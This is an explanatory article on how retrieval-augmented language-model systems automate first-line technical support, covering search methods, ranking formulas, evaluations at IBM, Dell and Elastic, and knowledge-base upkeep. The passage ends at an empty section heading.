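# Automating first-line technical support with retrieval over knowledge bases, and what it does to support staff and customers

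## What is first-line technical support, and how was it done before language models?

First-line technical support, also known as tier-one support, is the first contact for people who need help with software, a device or an account. It solves common problems and passes the rest to specialists. Software makers, internet providers and device makers run it for their customers, and most large organisations run an IT help desk for their employees. In the United States, about 729,500 people worked as computer user support specialists in 2024, at a median wage of $60,340 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Support Specialists*.

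Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, firms have moved a growing share of first-line support to software that searches their documents and past cases and uses a language model to write the answer. The easiest way to see what this software takes over is to follow one request through a support desk that doesn't use it.

### One ticket, from first message to closing

An employee at home starts the VPN (virtual private network), the program that securely connects her laptop to the company's internal network. It fails with an error message.

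She may try to fix it alone first. Atlassian's *Incident management for high-velocity teams*, a guide from a maker of help-desk software, calls this "level zero", where the user finds the answer on a help page without a support worker. Universities publish many such pages. MCC's *Global Protect Connection Failed Error Message*, from a community college in Nebraska, starts with the most common causes, such as starting the VPN before the laptop has joined the Wi-Fi. The advice is to check that the internet works, wait five to ten minutes, try again, and submit a ticket if that fails.

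A ticket is the record of one support request, from the first message to its closing. *The End-User Incident Management Process Can Be Improved* (2022), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US tax agency, the IRS, describes how tickets move through the agency's large internal help desk. A support worker checks who the caller is, writes down the caller's description of the fault and puts it in a category. The worker then sets a priority based on how many people are affected and how much the fault disrupts their work. If one employee cannot work and has no workaround, the ticket is Priority 3 of 4, with a target of two business days.

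Next the worker searches the knowledge base, the collection of articles, manuals, procedures and past cases used to answer support questions. The procedure for a VPN login failure can be very short. GRCC's *Troubleshooting GlobalProtect Authentication Issues* (2022), an article from a community college's help desk, has five steps: check that the account is active, that the password is current and that the user has the right entitlements; check that she belongs to a particular access group, and if she does, remove her and add her again; then have her try changing her password. The University of Pennsylvania's *University Client VPN Troubleshooting Guide* is much longer and covers two-step login, address lookup, clashes with a second VPN, rebooting and reinstalling. Under the guide, a forgotten password goes to the team that runs the university's logins, and a user missing from the access group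 goes to the team that manages groups. A support worker who opens a ticket with the central IT department attaches the VPN program's log files.

Passing a ticket on like this is called a handover, or escalation. Emory University's *Incident Roles and Responsibilities* describes three typical tiers. Tier one logs the ticket, tries to fix the problem using existing articles, and remains the ticket's owner throughout. Tier two is a group of specialists in one area, who investigate what tier one could not solve. Tier three is an expert in the service or the outside vendor that makes it. All three tiers write up repeatable fixes as new articles so that a lower tier can solve the same problem next time.

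Most tickets stay with the group that first receives them. TIGTA examined 96,116 IRS tickets, mostly from fiscal 2021, and found that 76,695 (80%) never left that group. The count excludes problems that the desk solved during the first call, which the IRS logged separately, so the share of all problems that needed only one group was even higher. Repeated reassignments were often mistakes. Of 35 tickets with four or more reassignments, about a third had been sent several times to the same wrong group or reassigned before someone completed a required task.

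The last step is closing the ticket. A support worker is supposed to get the user's agreement first, but 16 of 30 closed tickets that the auditors sampled had no such agreement on record. TIGTA's *Incident and Service Ticket Management Needs Improvement* (2026) found the same fault in 2,556 of 2,642 tickets (97%) from the two most urgent priority levels. Those tickets were mostly for widespread disruptions rather than individual users' problems, but they show that closing a ticket is weak evidence that the problem was fixed.

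Support for paying customers follows the same route. But while a help desk like GRCC's can open an employee's account and repair it, a call-centre worker helping with a home Wi-Fi router has to talk the customer through each step without seeing the router.

### What takes the skill

First-line workers spend much of their day repeating the same steps: they identify the issue, look up a procedure, walk the person through it, record the case, and pass it on if the procedure doesn't solve the problem. Looking up the procedure is easy, but identifying the issue is harder because people leave out what the worker most needs to know.

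Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping the Helper*, collected 57 real requests for help with phones and tablets from 27 people aged 60 to 87. The most common flaw, in 24 of the requests, was missing context, usually the device, operating system or app. Some wording was also unclear. For example, one person used "power going off" to mean that the phone had locked. When 48 younger adults read a selection of the requests as written, they reported understanding only 66% of them. Requests to a company help desk are probably easier to understand, because these came from older people, many of whom had already tried asking their families. Still, the difficulty of understanding requests explains why support workers spend so much of a call asking questions.

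*RAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on retrieving past support cases, describes a typical business IT ticket as opening with only an error code or a brief account of the problem. Guesses, checks and log files follow before anyone knows the cause.

Support workers often record tickets with too little care. IRS support workers had 185 codes to choose from for the cause of a fault, but TIGTA found that 83% of tickets had either no code or an uninformative one, such as "Not Listed", "Other" or "General Failure". Later systems search past tickets, among other sources.

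### Menus, help pages and rule-based chatbots

Organizations tried to automate first-line support long before language models. Phone menus sort callers before a support worker answers, and searchable help pages let customers read the articles that support workers use. The IRS had a self-help website for its employees, with a chatbot named Winnie for questions about Windows 10.

Early chatbots mostly ran on rules, and *Revolutionizing Customer Interactions* (2023) distinguishes two types. A decision-tree chatbot offers choices or yes-or-no questions, and the customer's clicks follow a fixed path to an answer. A keyword chatbot scans the customer's message for particular words and returns the reply assigned to them. Both are predictable and can send only text that someone at the firm has entered. *A Literature Survey of Recent Advances in Chatbots* (2022) points out that the rules take a long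 time to write, break easily and do not carry over from one subject to another. A sentence that matches no known pattern is also likely to get a wrong answer.

More advanced systems learned from examples. *Hi, how can I help you?* (Mani, Gantayat and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that IBM deployed across 675 internal support projects. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) compared each new question with about 455 prepared question-and-answer pairs per project. If it found a match with enough confidence, the user saw the prepared answer. Otherwise, the system asked a clarifying question, such as whether "a card" meant a debit or a credit card. If that failed, it used a search that compared words. A dissatisfied user could go to a person at any point. With the user's permission, the system could also carry out some fixes, such as a password reset.

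The classifier answered 106,033 questions and the clarifying step another 12,590. Neither answered the other 113,351, nearly half of the total, so these went to the word search, which returned existing passages for the user to read. Mani and colleagues do not report how many of those users found their answer there.

Even a good word search struggles with support questions, because the people who write troubleshooting guides already know the solution and write in its terms, while the person with the problem describes a symptom. Pan, Ravva and colleagues (2026) make this point in *TSG Suggester* about Microsoft's cloud engineers, whose guides may share almost no words with reports of the failures they fix. If trained engineers run into this, customers will too. An employee's search for "can't get to my files from home" will not match Chico State's *GlobalProtect VPN Troubleshooting Guide*,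 whose entries are exact error messages such as "Required client certificate is not found".

Even a perfect match can mislead a customer. The most common VPN error at Bowdoin College is "Network connection is unreachable", but according to Bowdoin's *Troubleshooting GlobalProtect VPN*, it usually appears when nothing is wrong, because the laptop is already on the campus network, where the VPN will not connect. Decision trees have a related weakness, since a tree that begins with a choice between "network", "account" and "device" requires customers to diagnose the problem before they get help.

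Sharifi and colleagues tested how much search results depend on the question. They searched Google for 48 of their requests as originally worded, ignoring AI-written results, and found a correct solution for 35%. Then GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, generated follow-up questions, received the answers from the saved conversations, and rewrote each request as a short search query. With these queries, Google returned a correct solution for 69%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra facts from that of the better wording. The gain also depended on the model, as rewrites by a smaller one, OS-ATLAS, left the result at 35%.

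### What a language model adds, and what it lacks

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes answers by repeating such predictions. During training it also learns which wordings mean roughly the same thing. It can connect "can't get to my files from home" with an article on VPN login failures, ask which error message appeared, and explain the fix in ordinary language. Rule-based chatbots could do this only if someone had anticipated the exact exchange.

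A general language model lacks the firm's own information. It can suggest checking the password. But if the fix at one particular company is to remove the user from a certain access group and add her back, the model can't draw on that instruction, because it is in a private knowledge base that was not part of the training text. The model may well produce a plausible answer anyway, and some of it may be fabricated, meaning that neither the model's sources nor the facts support it.

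One remedy is to train the model further on the firm's cases. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is expensive, can damage what the model had already learned, and has to be repeated as new cases come in. Firms usually choose retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead, in which software searches the firm's documents and gives the passages it finds to the model, which uses them to write its answer. When a procedure changes, someone edits the article without retraining the model. RAG also suits firms that avoid the largest commercial models because of cost or privacy. *Retrieval Augmented Generation-Based Incident Resolution Recommendation System for IT Support* (Toro Isaza, Nidd and colleagues, 2024) explains that a smaller model may cover the client's field poorly, and that retrieval supplies the missing knowledge. According to *FACTS About Building Retrieval Augmented Generation-based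 Chatbots* (2024), the chip maker NVIDIA built its internal IT help chatbot this way, using the help desk's existing articles.

### Answering systems and assistants

A firm can use the same technology to build an answering system, which replies to customers directly, or an assistant, which suggests replies or documents to a support worker, who decides what to send. IBM built both kinds before language models, with an "Employee Assist" for people with problems and an "Agent Assist" for the support workers helping them ("agent" is the usual industry term for a support worker). Some firms now run both from one tool. *Breaking down the tiers*, from the search software company Elastic, describes a single application that customers use as a chatbot and support engineers use to prepare their replies.

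In the VPN example, an employee using an answering system describes her error and gets a list of steps to try, and perhaps no support worker ever hears about it. With an assistant, she still talks to a support worker, who has the right checklist on screen within seconds and can see that her account is missing from the access group. If the software retrieves the wrong article, the support worker has a chance to notice. With an answering system, only the employee can catch the mistake, and she asked because she did not know the answer.

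The economics also differ, because an answering system can take requests away from the desk, while an assistant changes how quickly and how well people handle the requests that still arrive. Evidence about one does not carry over to the other. Elastic, which has a product to sell, predicts that generative AI will eliminate the lower support tiers, and that prediction is about answering systems.

### The basic measures

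Five measures recur in the evidence, and a firm's savings can look large or small depending on which one it picks.

The deflection rate is the share of requests that never reach a person, whether or not the problem went away, so an employee who gives up on the chatbot and drives to the office counts as deflected.

The resolution rate is the share of requests that end with the customer's problem solved. The stated tests for what counts as solved vary a good deal. UNM's *Service Desk Standard* (2016), a draft from the University of New Mexico, distinguishes problems solved during the first contact from those solved without escalation to another group. UCF IT's *Incident Management Policy Procedure* (2017), from the University of Central Florida, counts a problem as solved on the first call even if a higher tier solved it, as long as the customer was still on the line.

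A repeat contact occurs when a customer comes back about the same issue within a set number of days, which suggests that the earlier answer did not work. Counting repeat contacts leaves out customers who gave up. The customer rating is the score customers give in a survey, typically after the ticket closes, and it covers only those who reply. Handling time is how long a support worker spends on one request. A short time may mean that the worker is skilled or that they rushed the customer.

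A help desk can do well on some of these measures and poorly on others. TIGTA found that in fiscal 2021 the IRS help desk met its goals for call handling time and first-level resolution every month but missed its customer satisfaction goal every month.

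## How does a system find and write an answer from a knowledge base?

Before any customer writes in, a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system splits the knowledge base into short passages and indexes them. When a message arrives, the system turns it into a search query, finds the passages that match best, and gives them to a language model with the question to write the answer. In this basic form, the model plays no part in the search (Weber, 2026, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*). In newer systems, the model runs the search itself, which often finds more but can take minutes.

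### Splitting and indexing the documents

A support article may cover a dozen problems when the customer has only one, so software splits each article into passages, called chunks. Dell uses chunks of 512 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), or a little under 400 English words. Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026) explain in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, a study of Dell's system, that search models generally match short passages on a single subject more reliably than whole documents.

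Cutting documents into passages can also split a procedure, such as a VPN fix, so that no passage contains all its steps. One remedy is to let neighbouring passages overlap. The IT-support recommender that Toro Isaza and colleagues built at IBM uses 2,500-token passages that overlap by 250 tokens.

Each passage has a label that records its article and its position there, so the system can link the answer to its source. Other labels can record the product and who may read the page. Before searching, the system can use these to exclude articles about other products and internal pages that customers must not see.

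The software then builds a keyword index, an embedding index, or both. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word, like the index of a book. For an embedding index, an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

A system can search a description of an article instead of the article itself. Elastic's support assistant searches more than 300,000 documents, and at first it compared the meaning of each question with a document's title and summary. According to Elastic's *GenAI for customer support*, this failed for product manuals because the "summary" was only the first few characters of the page. Elastic then had GPT-4 write a proper summary of each page, a one-line description, a set of tags and a list of questions that the page answers. The questions help when guides and customers use different words, because they are worded more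 like a customer's own question. These additions don't help if the article is missing or out of date.

### Turning the message into a query

A customer's message often makes a poor search query. Cases that reach IBM's recommender tend to have a vague subject line and a long, convoluted description, so the system uses Mixtral, a fairly small language model, to condense both into one short question.

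Follow-up questions are also difficult because they can depend on earlier messages. Elastic gives the example of a customer who asks how to configure its software on Linux and then writes "What about Windows?" A search for those three words alone finds little of use, so the system has to rebuild the full question from the conversation.

In another method, HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), the model writes a short imaginary answer and the system searches with that instead of the question, because it looks more like a support article. For "can't get to my files from home", the imaginary answer might mention a VPN, a login and a password. Some of its details may be wrong, but the customer never sees it.

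Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, tested HyDE on four public document collections. They scored each search using nDCG@10, which measures from 0 to 100 how near the top of the first ten results the relevant documents appear. HyDE raised the average score from 50.3 to 52.8, but the whole gain came from one collection, where the inputs were statements to verify. On the collection most like technical support, where the task was to find earlier forum posts that answered the same question, the score fell from 45.8 to 42.8. Rewriting every message with HyDE may therefore improve or worsen the search.

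### Keyword search

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The standard formula is BM25, which Sunil, V and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\,\in\,q\,\cap\,d}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k+1)}{f(t,d)+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here *q* is the query, *d* is a passage, and the sum runs over every word *t* that appears in both. The count *f(t,d)* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |*d*| is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average length of all passages. The settings *k* and *b* are often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is a weight for rarity. If *n* of *N* passages contain the word, a common version of the weight is

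$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$$

A passage's score increases for every query word it contains. Rare words add more, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and matches in long passages add somewhat less because long passages are more likely to contain query words by chance.

Suppose a knowledge base has 10,000 passages. An error code appears in 5 of them, "VPN" in 500 and "connection" in 2,000. Their rarity weights are about 7.5, 3.0 and 1.6. In a passage of average length, one mention of the error code scores 7.5 points, while ten mentions of "VPN" score only 5.9. This is why keyword search suits exact error codes. But an article that shares no words with the query "can't get to my files from home" scores zero.

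### Embedding search

Embedding search can find that article. The system converts the query into a list of numbers with the same embedding model that it used for the passages, and then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

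The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. With each list treated as an arrow, the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common.

Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. The message about files has the embedding (0.9, 0.4), an article on VPN login failures has (0.8, 0.6), and an article on printer jams has (0.1, 0.9). The message's similarity is 0.97 to the VPN article and 0.50 to the printer article, so the VPN article ranks higher even though it shares no words with the message. Elastic began with keyword search alone and added embeddings to find such matches.

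Embeddings do badly with codes and version numbers, because two codes that differ by one digit can get nearly the same embedding. Elastic's customers often ask about security flaws by their number in a public catalogue, such as CVE-2019-11756. One question named three such flaws, but only one of the top three results was about any of them, even though the assistant searched by keyword as well as by embedding. Engineers fixed this by giving a match in the title of a security article ten times the normal weight.

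Version numbers caused a worse failure. A user asked the assistant to compare versions 8.14.2 and 8.14.3 of Elastic's main product. The search returned pages about other products, and the model answered that, as of its last update, neither version had been released. Elastic added a small program that picks version numbers out of the question and ranks pages about those versions higher. Near-identical copies of the same manual page for different versions had also been filling the top three search results, so Elastic kept only the best-matching copy.

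On twelve test questions, the average share of relevant pages among the top three results rose from 39% to 69% after all the changes. This somewhat overstates how well the new search works, because the test included the kinds of question that the engineers had just fixed it to handle.

The rule that codes need keywords and vague symptoms need embeddings does not always hold. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on about 500,000 invented documents from a fictional technology company, including chat messages, emails and support tickets. With BM25, a keyword search method, the system answered 68.8% of 500 questions correctly, against 51.4% with embeddings. BM25 did better even on the 125 questions that deliberately shared few words with the right document, by 44.8% to 32.8%.

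One likely reason is that embedding models are trained mostly on public text, which contains few internal project names and acronyms. A language model wrote the documents and the test used only one embedding model, so the size of the gap may be different at a real help desk. The result is still a reason for a firm to test both methods on its own documents. Both methods also found a smaller share of the right documents as the collection grew, so it makes sense to filter by product first.

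### Combining the two lists

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. They can't simply add the scores, because a BM25 score has no upper limit while a cosine never exceeds 1. Elastic adds them with weights that its engineers set by hand. A simpler method is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and uses only each document's position in each list. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) introduced it in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*:

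$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_{\text{lists}}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}(d)}$$

Suppose the employee with the VPN problem writes, "VPN error, can't get to my files from home." Article A is a list of VPN error messages, and Article B explains how to restore an account's VPN access.

| Article | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 | 0.0320 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 | 0.0323 |

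Article B comes first. Each article tops one list, so the order depends on the other list, where B's third place beats A's fourth.

The constant 60 keeps a first place in one list from deciding the combined ranking. A passage that ranks tenth in both lists scores 0.0286, well above the 0.0164 of a passage that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other. This limits the effect of one search returning very poor results, but it can also push down the only passage that contains the customer's error code if the embedding search missed it.

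Cormack and colleagues chose a constant of 60 in a pilot test and found that every value they tried from 10 to 100 gave nearly the same accuracy. Across their search experiments, the merged list beat the best single list by about 4% to 5% on average.

### Re-ranking

The first search has to be fast, so it compares the query with numbers that the software calculated in advance. A re-ranker then examines the ten or twenty best candidates more carefully. The common type, a cross-encoder, is a small model that processes the question and one passage together and scores how well they fit. If an employee writes that her password works but the VPN still denies her access, the cross-encoder can rank the article on access groups above the one on forgotten passwords. Processing every passage in the knowledge base this way would take far too long.

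When Ferrazzi and colleagues re-ranked the top 20 documents, the average score on two collections rose from 45.5 to 48.0, and to 49.5 when they also rewrote the questions. Re-ranking took at most 2% of the total time and the search at most 5%. The language model took nearly all the rest, split about evenly between rewriting the question and writing the answer.

IBM's re-ranker instead makes new embeddings with a model trained on IBM's own support questions and compares them by cosine similarity. It uses the original case as well as the condensed question, so a detail that Mixtral left out can still affect the ranking.

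### Writing the answer and deciding whether to send it

The language model then receives a prompt containing the question, the best passages, a set of instructions and usually the conversation so far. Elastic's assistant initially included only the top three search results, because many users shared limited computing capacity. IBM instructs its model to answer from the passages and, if they are insufficient, to state that it cannot give an accurate answer.

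To cite sources, the software can number the passages, instruct the model to put the supporting passage's number beside each claim, and turn the numbers into links. Readers can use the links to check the answer, but a linked page may not support the claim.

Some systems check the draft before anyone sees it. A second call to a language model can compare each claim with the retrieved passages and reject the draft if they don't support it. Weber describes "guardrail" components that check messages against safety rules, access rights or legal requirements, and block or change those that violate them.

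The system then has to answer, ask a question or hand the case over. If the fix depends on which error the employee sees, and she has not said, the system should ask. If the passages contain a procedure she can follow herself, it can answer. If the fix is to remove her account from an access group and add it again, which she cannot do, the system must hand the case to a support worker unless it has permission to make the change.

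A simple router can make part of this decision before the search by comparing the message with sample questions that the knowledge base does and does not cover. Ferrazzi and colleagues tested such a router against a language model that decided whether to search. The model did slightly better on finance and English grammar, where the limits of the subject were clear. It did much worse on a general fact-checking collection, scoring 65 out of 100 against the router's 88.

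A system can also make this decision after retrieving the passages. The test by Sun and colleagues included 20 questions whose answers were not in the documents. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, recognised all 20 as unanswerable, whichever search method supplied the passages. Wrong answers still get through, as a later section explains.

### IBM's recommender of 2024

Toro Isaza and colleagues published what they describe as the first evaluation of a RAG system that recommends solutions to IT support cases. The system's models are now old, but few later papers describe a support system in as much detail or test one on as many real cases.

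The team collected almost 19,000 cases across nine software products. Product experts marked whether each case could be solved from the customer's first message alone. If it could, they supplied a clear question, a link to the right document and the correct answer. There were more than 5 million documents.

A new case first went to a classifier, because the recommender could not ask the customer questions and was meant only for cases that needed no further information. The team set the classifier to let doubtful cases through. On the six products in its training data, it let through 89% of the suitable cases, but only 31% of the cases it let through were suitable. The experts also found it hard to tell which cases were suitable, and when three of them labelled the same 120 cases, all three agreed on only half.

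Mixtral then condensed the case into a question, the embedding search found three documents, and the re-ranker put them in order. For each document, Mixtral wrote an answer from the three most relevant passages. A support worker would see three links with an answer under each, so in practice the system assists the worker.

The right document was among the top three results for 43% of 1,729 customer issues, compared with 30% for a Google search restricted to the same websites. Re-ranking improved retrieval substantially, but the model still received the wrong material in nearly 60% of cases.

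Search limited the system much more than writing did, and a bigger model would not have changed that. When given the correct document, Mixtral wrote answers that matched the experts' wording more closely than GPT-4o's did, even though GPT-4o was far larger.

A more detailed test compared the recommender's links with links chosen by experts. Support workers rated both without knowing which was which. For one product, 13 of the recommender's 19 links led to a solution, compared with 8 of the experts' 19. For another, the figures were 7 and 17 out of about 60. The samples are small, but they show how much performance can vary between products at one company. They also show that the "correct" link is partly a matter of opinion, so 43% probably understates how often the recommender found something useful.

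When the paper was published, the recommender was running inside the ticketing system, but support workers could not see its suggestions. The figures therefore come from tests, and the paper has no results on whether the suggestions helped anyone close a ticket.

### Dell's test of a second query

If search is the bottleneck, one remedy is to search more widely. Medrano and colleagues tested a popular way to do this at Dell. A language model wrote a second version of each question, and the system searched with both versions and merged the results using reciprocal rank fusion.

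Both arms of the test used the same realistic pipeline. Each search combined keywords with embeddings and returned ten passages, which a cross-encoder re-ranked. When there were two versions of the question, the system re-ranked each list separately, merged the lists and kept the top ten passages. The researchers tried three instructions for rewriting questions, using 115 questions that software had generated from known Dell articles. A search counted as successful if the results included any passage from the article used to generate the question.

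| Instruction for the second version | Right article first: one query → two | In top three: one query → two | In top ten: one query → two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword concisely | 30.4% → 25.2% | 37.4% → 38.3% | 51.3% → 47.8% |
| Make precise for troubleshooting | 29.6% → 27.8% | 36.5% → 40.9% | 50.4% → 46.1% |
| Make as different as possible | 29.6% → 27.8% | 36.5% → 40.9% | 50.4% → 44.3% |

The second query brought in new material. With the last two instructions, the two lists of ten shared only about one passage. But after re-ranking and cutting to ten passages, the results included the right article less often than before. The gains in the top three were small enough to be chance.

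Much of the loss comes from how rank fusion merges lists. When two lists of ten have almost nothing in common, the formula alternates between them and keeps about five passages from each. The second list's top results therefore displace a correct article ranked eighth on the original list. Many of the new passages also repeated what the system had already found or contained partly conflicting advice.

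Re-ranking the merged list again did not help either. Using the rewritten question instead of the original for this step reduced the share of searches with the right article in first place to between 8% and 16%, because the rewriting had changed the question's meaning.

The second query also raised the average search time from 54.6 to 66.0 seconds. Medrano and colleagues conclude that in a mature system, how it orders the results and chooses what to pass on matters more than how broadly it searches.

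This result concerns searching with two wordings of the same question, not combining keywords with embeddings, which Dell's system did throughout. Dell's test questions were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. IBM's team had considered synthetic questions but rejected them after finding that real customers wrote longer messages with more irrelevant detail. A second wording may help more with messages like those. Even at Dell, it found the right article in a small minority of cases when the original question had failed.

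### When the model runs the search

In the newer form, often called agentic RAG, the language model decides what to search for, reads the results and decides what to do next. It repeats these steps until it judges the task complete.

For the VPN problem, the model might first search for "VPN login failure" and find that the fix depends on the error message. It then asks the employee for the exact text, searches again using her reply, and opens the full article instead of relying on one passage. If the article's instructions include checking the access group, the model can call a tool that looks up her account. A tool is a function that other software makes available to the model, such as a search, an account lookup or a password reset.

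The model can only produce text, so to reset a password it writes a request that names the tool and the account. The surrounding software holds the necessary credentials, carries out the request and returns the result. The firm can therefore limit what the model does by controlling which requests the software accepts.

Some tests now cover this whole process. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates customer support at a bank. The model can find out about many account tools only by finding the article that mentions them, and a common failure is guessing what the customer means instead of asking.

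Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, measured what repeated searching adds to a single search. Their system, built at NVIDIA, gives the model the question and the results of one ordinary embedding search, then lets it search again any number of times. In successful runs, the model used what it had just read to sharpen the next query, kept rephrasing until something useful appeared, and split complicated questions into simple ones. If a run crashed, the software merged the results so far by reciprocal rank fusion.

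The loop raised nDCG@10 by an average of 8.7 points over ordinary search with the same embedding model. Most of the gain came from a benchmark of reasoning problems, where the score rose from 38.3 to 50.8. On business documents, which are closer to a support knowledge base, the score rose from 64.4 to 69.2.

On the business documents, the loop took 107 seconds, about 160 times as long as the 0.67 seconds for an ordinary search. The model also processed an average of 764,000 input tokens per question, because it has to reread the growing record of its work at every step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 searched 9.2 times per question and took 136 seconds. The open model gpt-oss-120b searched 2.4 times, took 79 seconds and found less.

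Another version lets the model use ordinary file commands to list folders, search for exact text and open documents. Sun and colleagues allowed such a system up to ten minutes per question. It answered 60.6% correctly, compared with 68.8% for a single BM25 search. However, its answers contained more of the required facts (61% against 56%), and it collected far fewer irrelevant documents. Once it had found one useful file, it could look through the neighbouring ones. This helps when a fix is spread over several articles, but most first-line questions need only one.

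The loop does not always add so much time and computation. In the comparison by Ferrazzi and colleagues, a model that controlled its own search took about 1.5 times as long as a fixed pipeline and read 3.3 times as many tokens. The increase was smaller here because the model searched again for only 10% of questions. About half of the documents it then found were the same as before. The model was better than the fixed pipeline at rewording queries, but its final selection of documents was worse than the re-ranker's (43.9 against 49.5). Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest letting the model decide whether to search and what to search for, and using a separate re-ranker to order the results.

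## What must the knowledge base contain, and who keeps it up to date?

A retrieval system can only find fixes that someone has written down, and it may return one that no longer works in the current version. Most written support knowledge is in official documentation or old tickets. *Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026) compares the two at Purdue University's research computing centre, which supports scientists using its shared computers. The centre's user guides are authoritative and current, but they describe how the system is designed to work and leave out the particular errors users see. The tickets record what fixed those errors, but they also contain other people's data and go out of date as the system changes, and nobody has time to tidy them.

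### Where ordinary documents fail

People fill the gaps in a help page without noticing. If an article on the VPN begins with "open the connection settings", an employee will click around until she finds them. A language model given the same passage can only repeat the vague instruction or guess where the settings are.

Pages that cover several versions cause another problem. A person can use the headings to find the Windows instructions and skip the Mac ones, but when software splits the page into passages, a passage may lose its heading. Purdue's system therefore puts the section heading at the start of every passage. It also never splits a block of commands.

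Purdue also has near-identical pages for each of its computing clusters and, like Elastic, keeps only one copy in the search results. The developers first raised the scores of pages about the cluster the user named, but this pushed useful general pages out of the results, so they now move pages about other clusters to the bottom. Duplicates that disagree are harder to deal with. If someone corrects only one copy of an article, the model may receive both, with nothing in the text to show which is right.

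Pictures that help people may never reach the model. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 5.1*, part of a widely used guide to writing support articles, encourages screenshots and short videos, partly because they help readers who speak another language. But the program that collects Purdue's web pages discards images. The model in such a system never receives an instruction shown only as a red circle around a button. The simplest remedy is to write the step out as well.

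### One problem per article

The Consortium is a non-profit association. Its guide to a method called knowledge-centered service (KCS) recommends dividing each article into a few fixed fields. The table shows how the access-group fix from the earlier VPN example might look in this form.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Issue, in the customer's words | Can't get to my files from home. The VPN refuses my login. |
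| Environment | VPN program and version, Windows 11 |
| Cause | The account's access-group membership is not working |
| Cause test | The password works elsewhere, and the account is listed in the group |
| Resolution | Contact the help desk and give the exact error message |
| Internal resolution, hidden from customers | Remove the account from the group, add it again, and ask the user to log in |

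Each article should cover one cause. "I can't print" may mean that the printer is out of paper or that the paper has jammed, so it needs two articles. An "if-then" in a fix is also a sign that the article should be split. The guide was written for human readers long before language models, but these rules suit retrieval too. A short article about one situation is more likely to fit into a single passage, and the environment field gives the software a version label to filter by.

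Splitting content across articles adds maintenance work, because a change to a step that five articles share means five edits. The Consortium limits this by having workers add a new product version to an existing article when the same fix still applies.

Airbnb rewrote its support procedures for language models. *LLM-Friendly Knowledge Representation for Customer Support* (2025) describes a format that sets out the customer's intent, the relevant context and the action to take. In the company's internal experiments, the format and other changes together improved the models' performance on support tasks.

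### Who may see an article, and when it expires

Every KCS article has a label for its audience (employees only, one department, partners, customers or the public) and another for how much the firm trusts it. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 5.2* defines four levels: work in progress, not validated, validated and archived. An archived article disappears from ordinary searches but stays in the system so that links from old tickets still work.

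A firm can use the same labels to filter the search. A system that answers customers directly might search only validated articles that customers may read, while one that assists support workers might also show them unvalidated articles, with a warning. When an article contains both a public and an internal resolution, each passage needs its own label, because the model may repeat any internal note in its prompt.

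The Consortium opposes reviewing articles on a schedule, because many will never be used again. Its rule is "reuse is review", meaning that a support worker who uses an article also checks it and corrects any errors. This makes sense when support workers read the articles. But when an answering system sends the steps straight to customers, a popular article can go for months without an expert looking at it. Expiry dates then become more useful, at least for the articles that the system uses most. An article that nobody checks by its expiry date drops out of the search.

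### Turning old tickets into knowledge

The simplest way to use past tickets is to index them like any other document, but splitting a long ticket can separate the symptom at the top from the fix twenty messages later. In 2024 LinkedIn described a system that avoided this by storing tickets as a graph, which connected the parts of each ticket and linked related tickets to one another. When a question matched one part of a ticket, the system could follow the connections to the fix.

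In LinkedIn's tests, the graph raised the mean reciprocal rank by 77.6% over an ordinary search. This measure scores each search 1 if the first relevant result comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the scores. LinkedIn reported that the median time to resolve an issue fell by 28.6% after its customer service team began using the system. Newer models can read an entire ticket at once, which removes part of the reason for the graph.

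Sometimes the ticket doesn't contain the fix, because a programmer repaired the product and explained the repair only in the record of the code change. *RAG4Tickets* (Bagar, 2025) indexed 15,000 tickets and 6,500 code changes, with about 3,200 explicit links between them, from a large project that was moving to a new version of React, a toolkit for building web pages. A relevant past case or code change was usually among the first five results, and the generated suggestions scored 84% for factual consistency.

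Average resolution time fell from 18.5 to 10.2 hours in three teams that adopted the system. Bagar does not describe a comparison group, and teams partway through a migration probably get faster anyway as they see the same faults again. The users were software developers rather than first-line support workers. The project does illustrate how quickly old fixes go out of date, since a repair for one version of React can be wrong for the next.

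### Drafting articles from conversations

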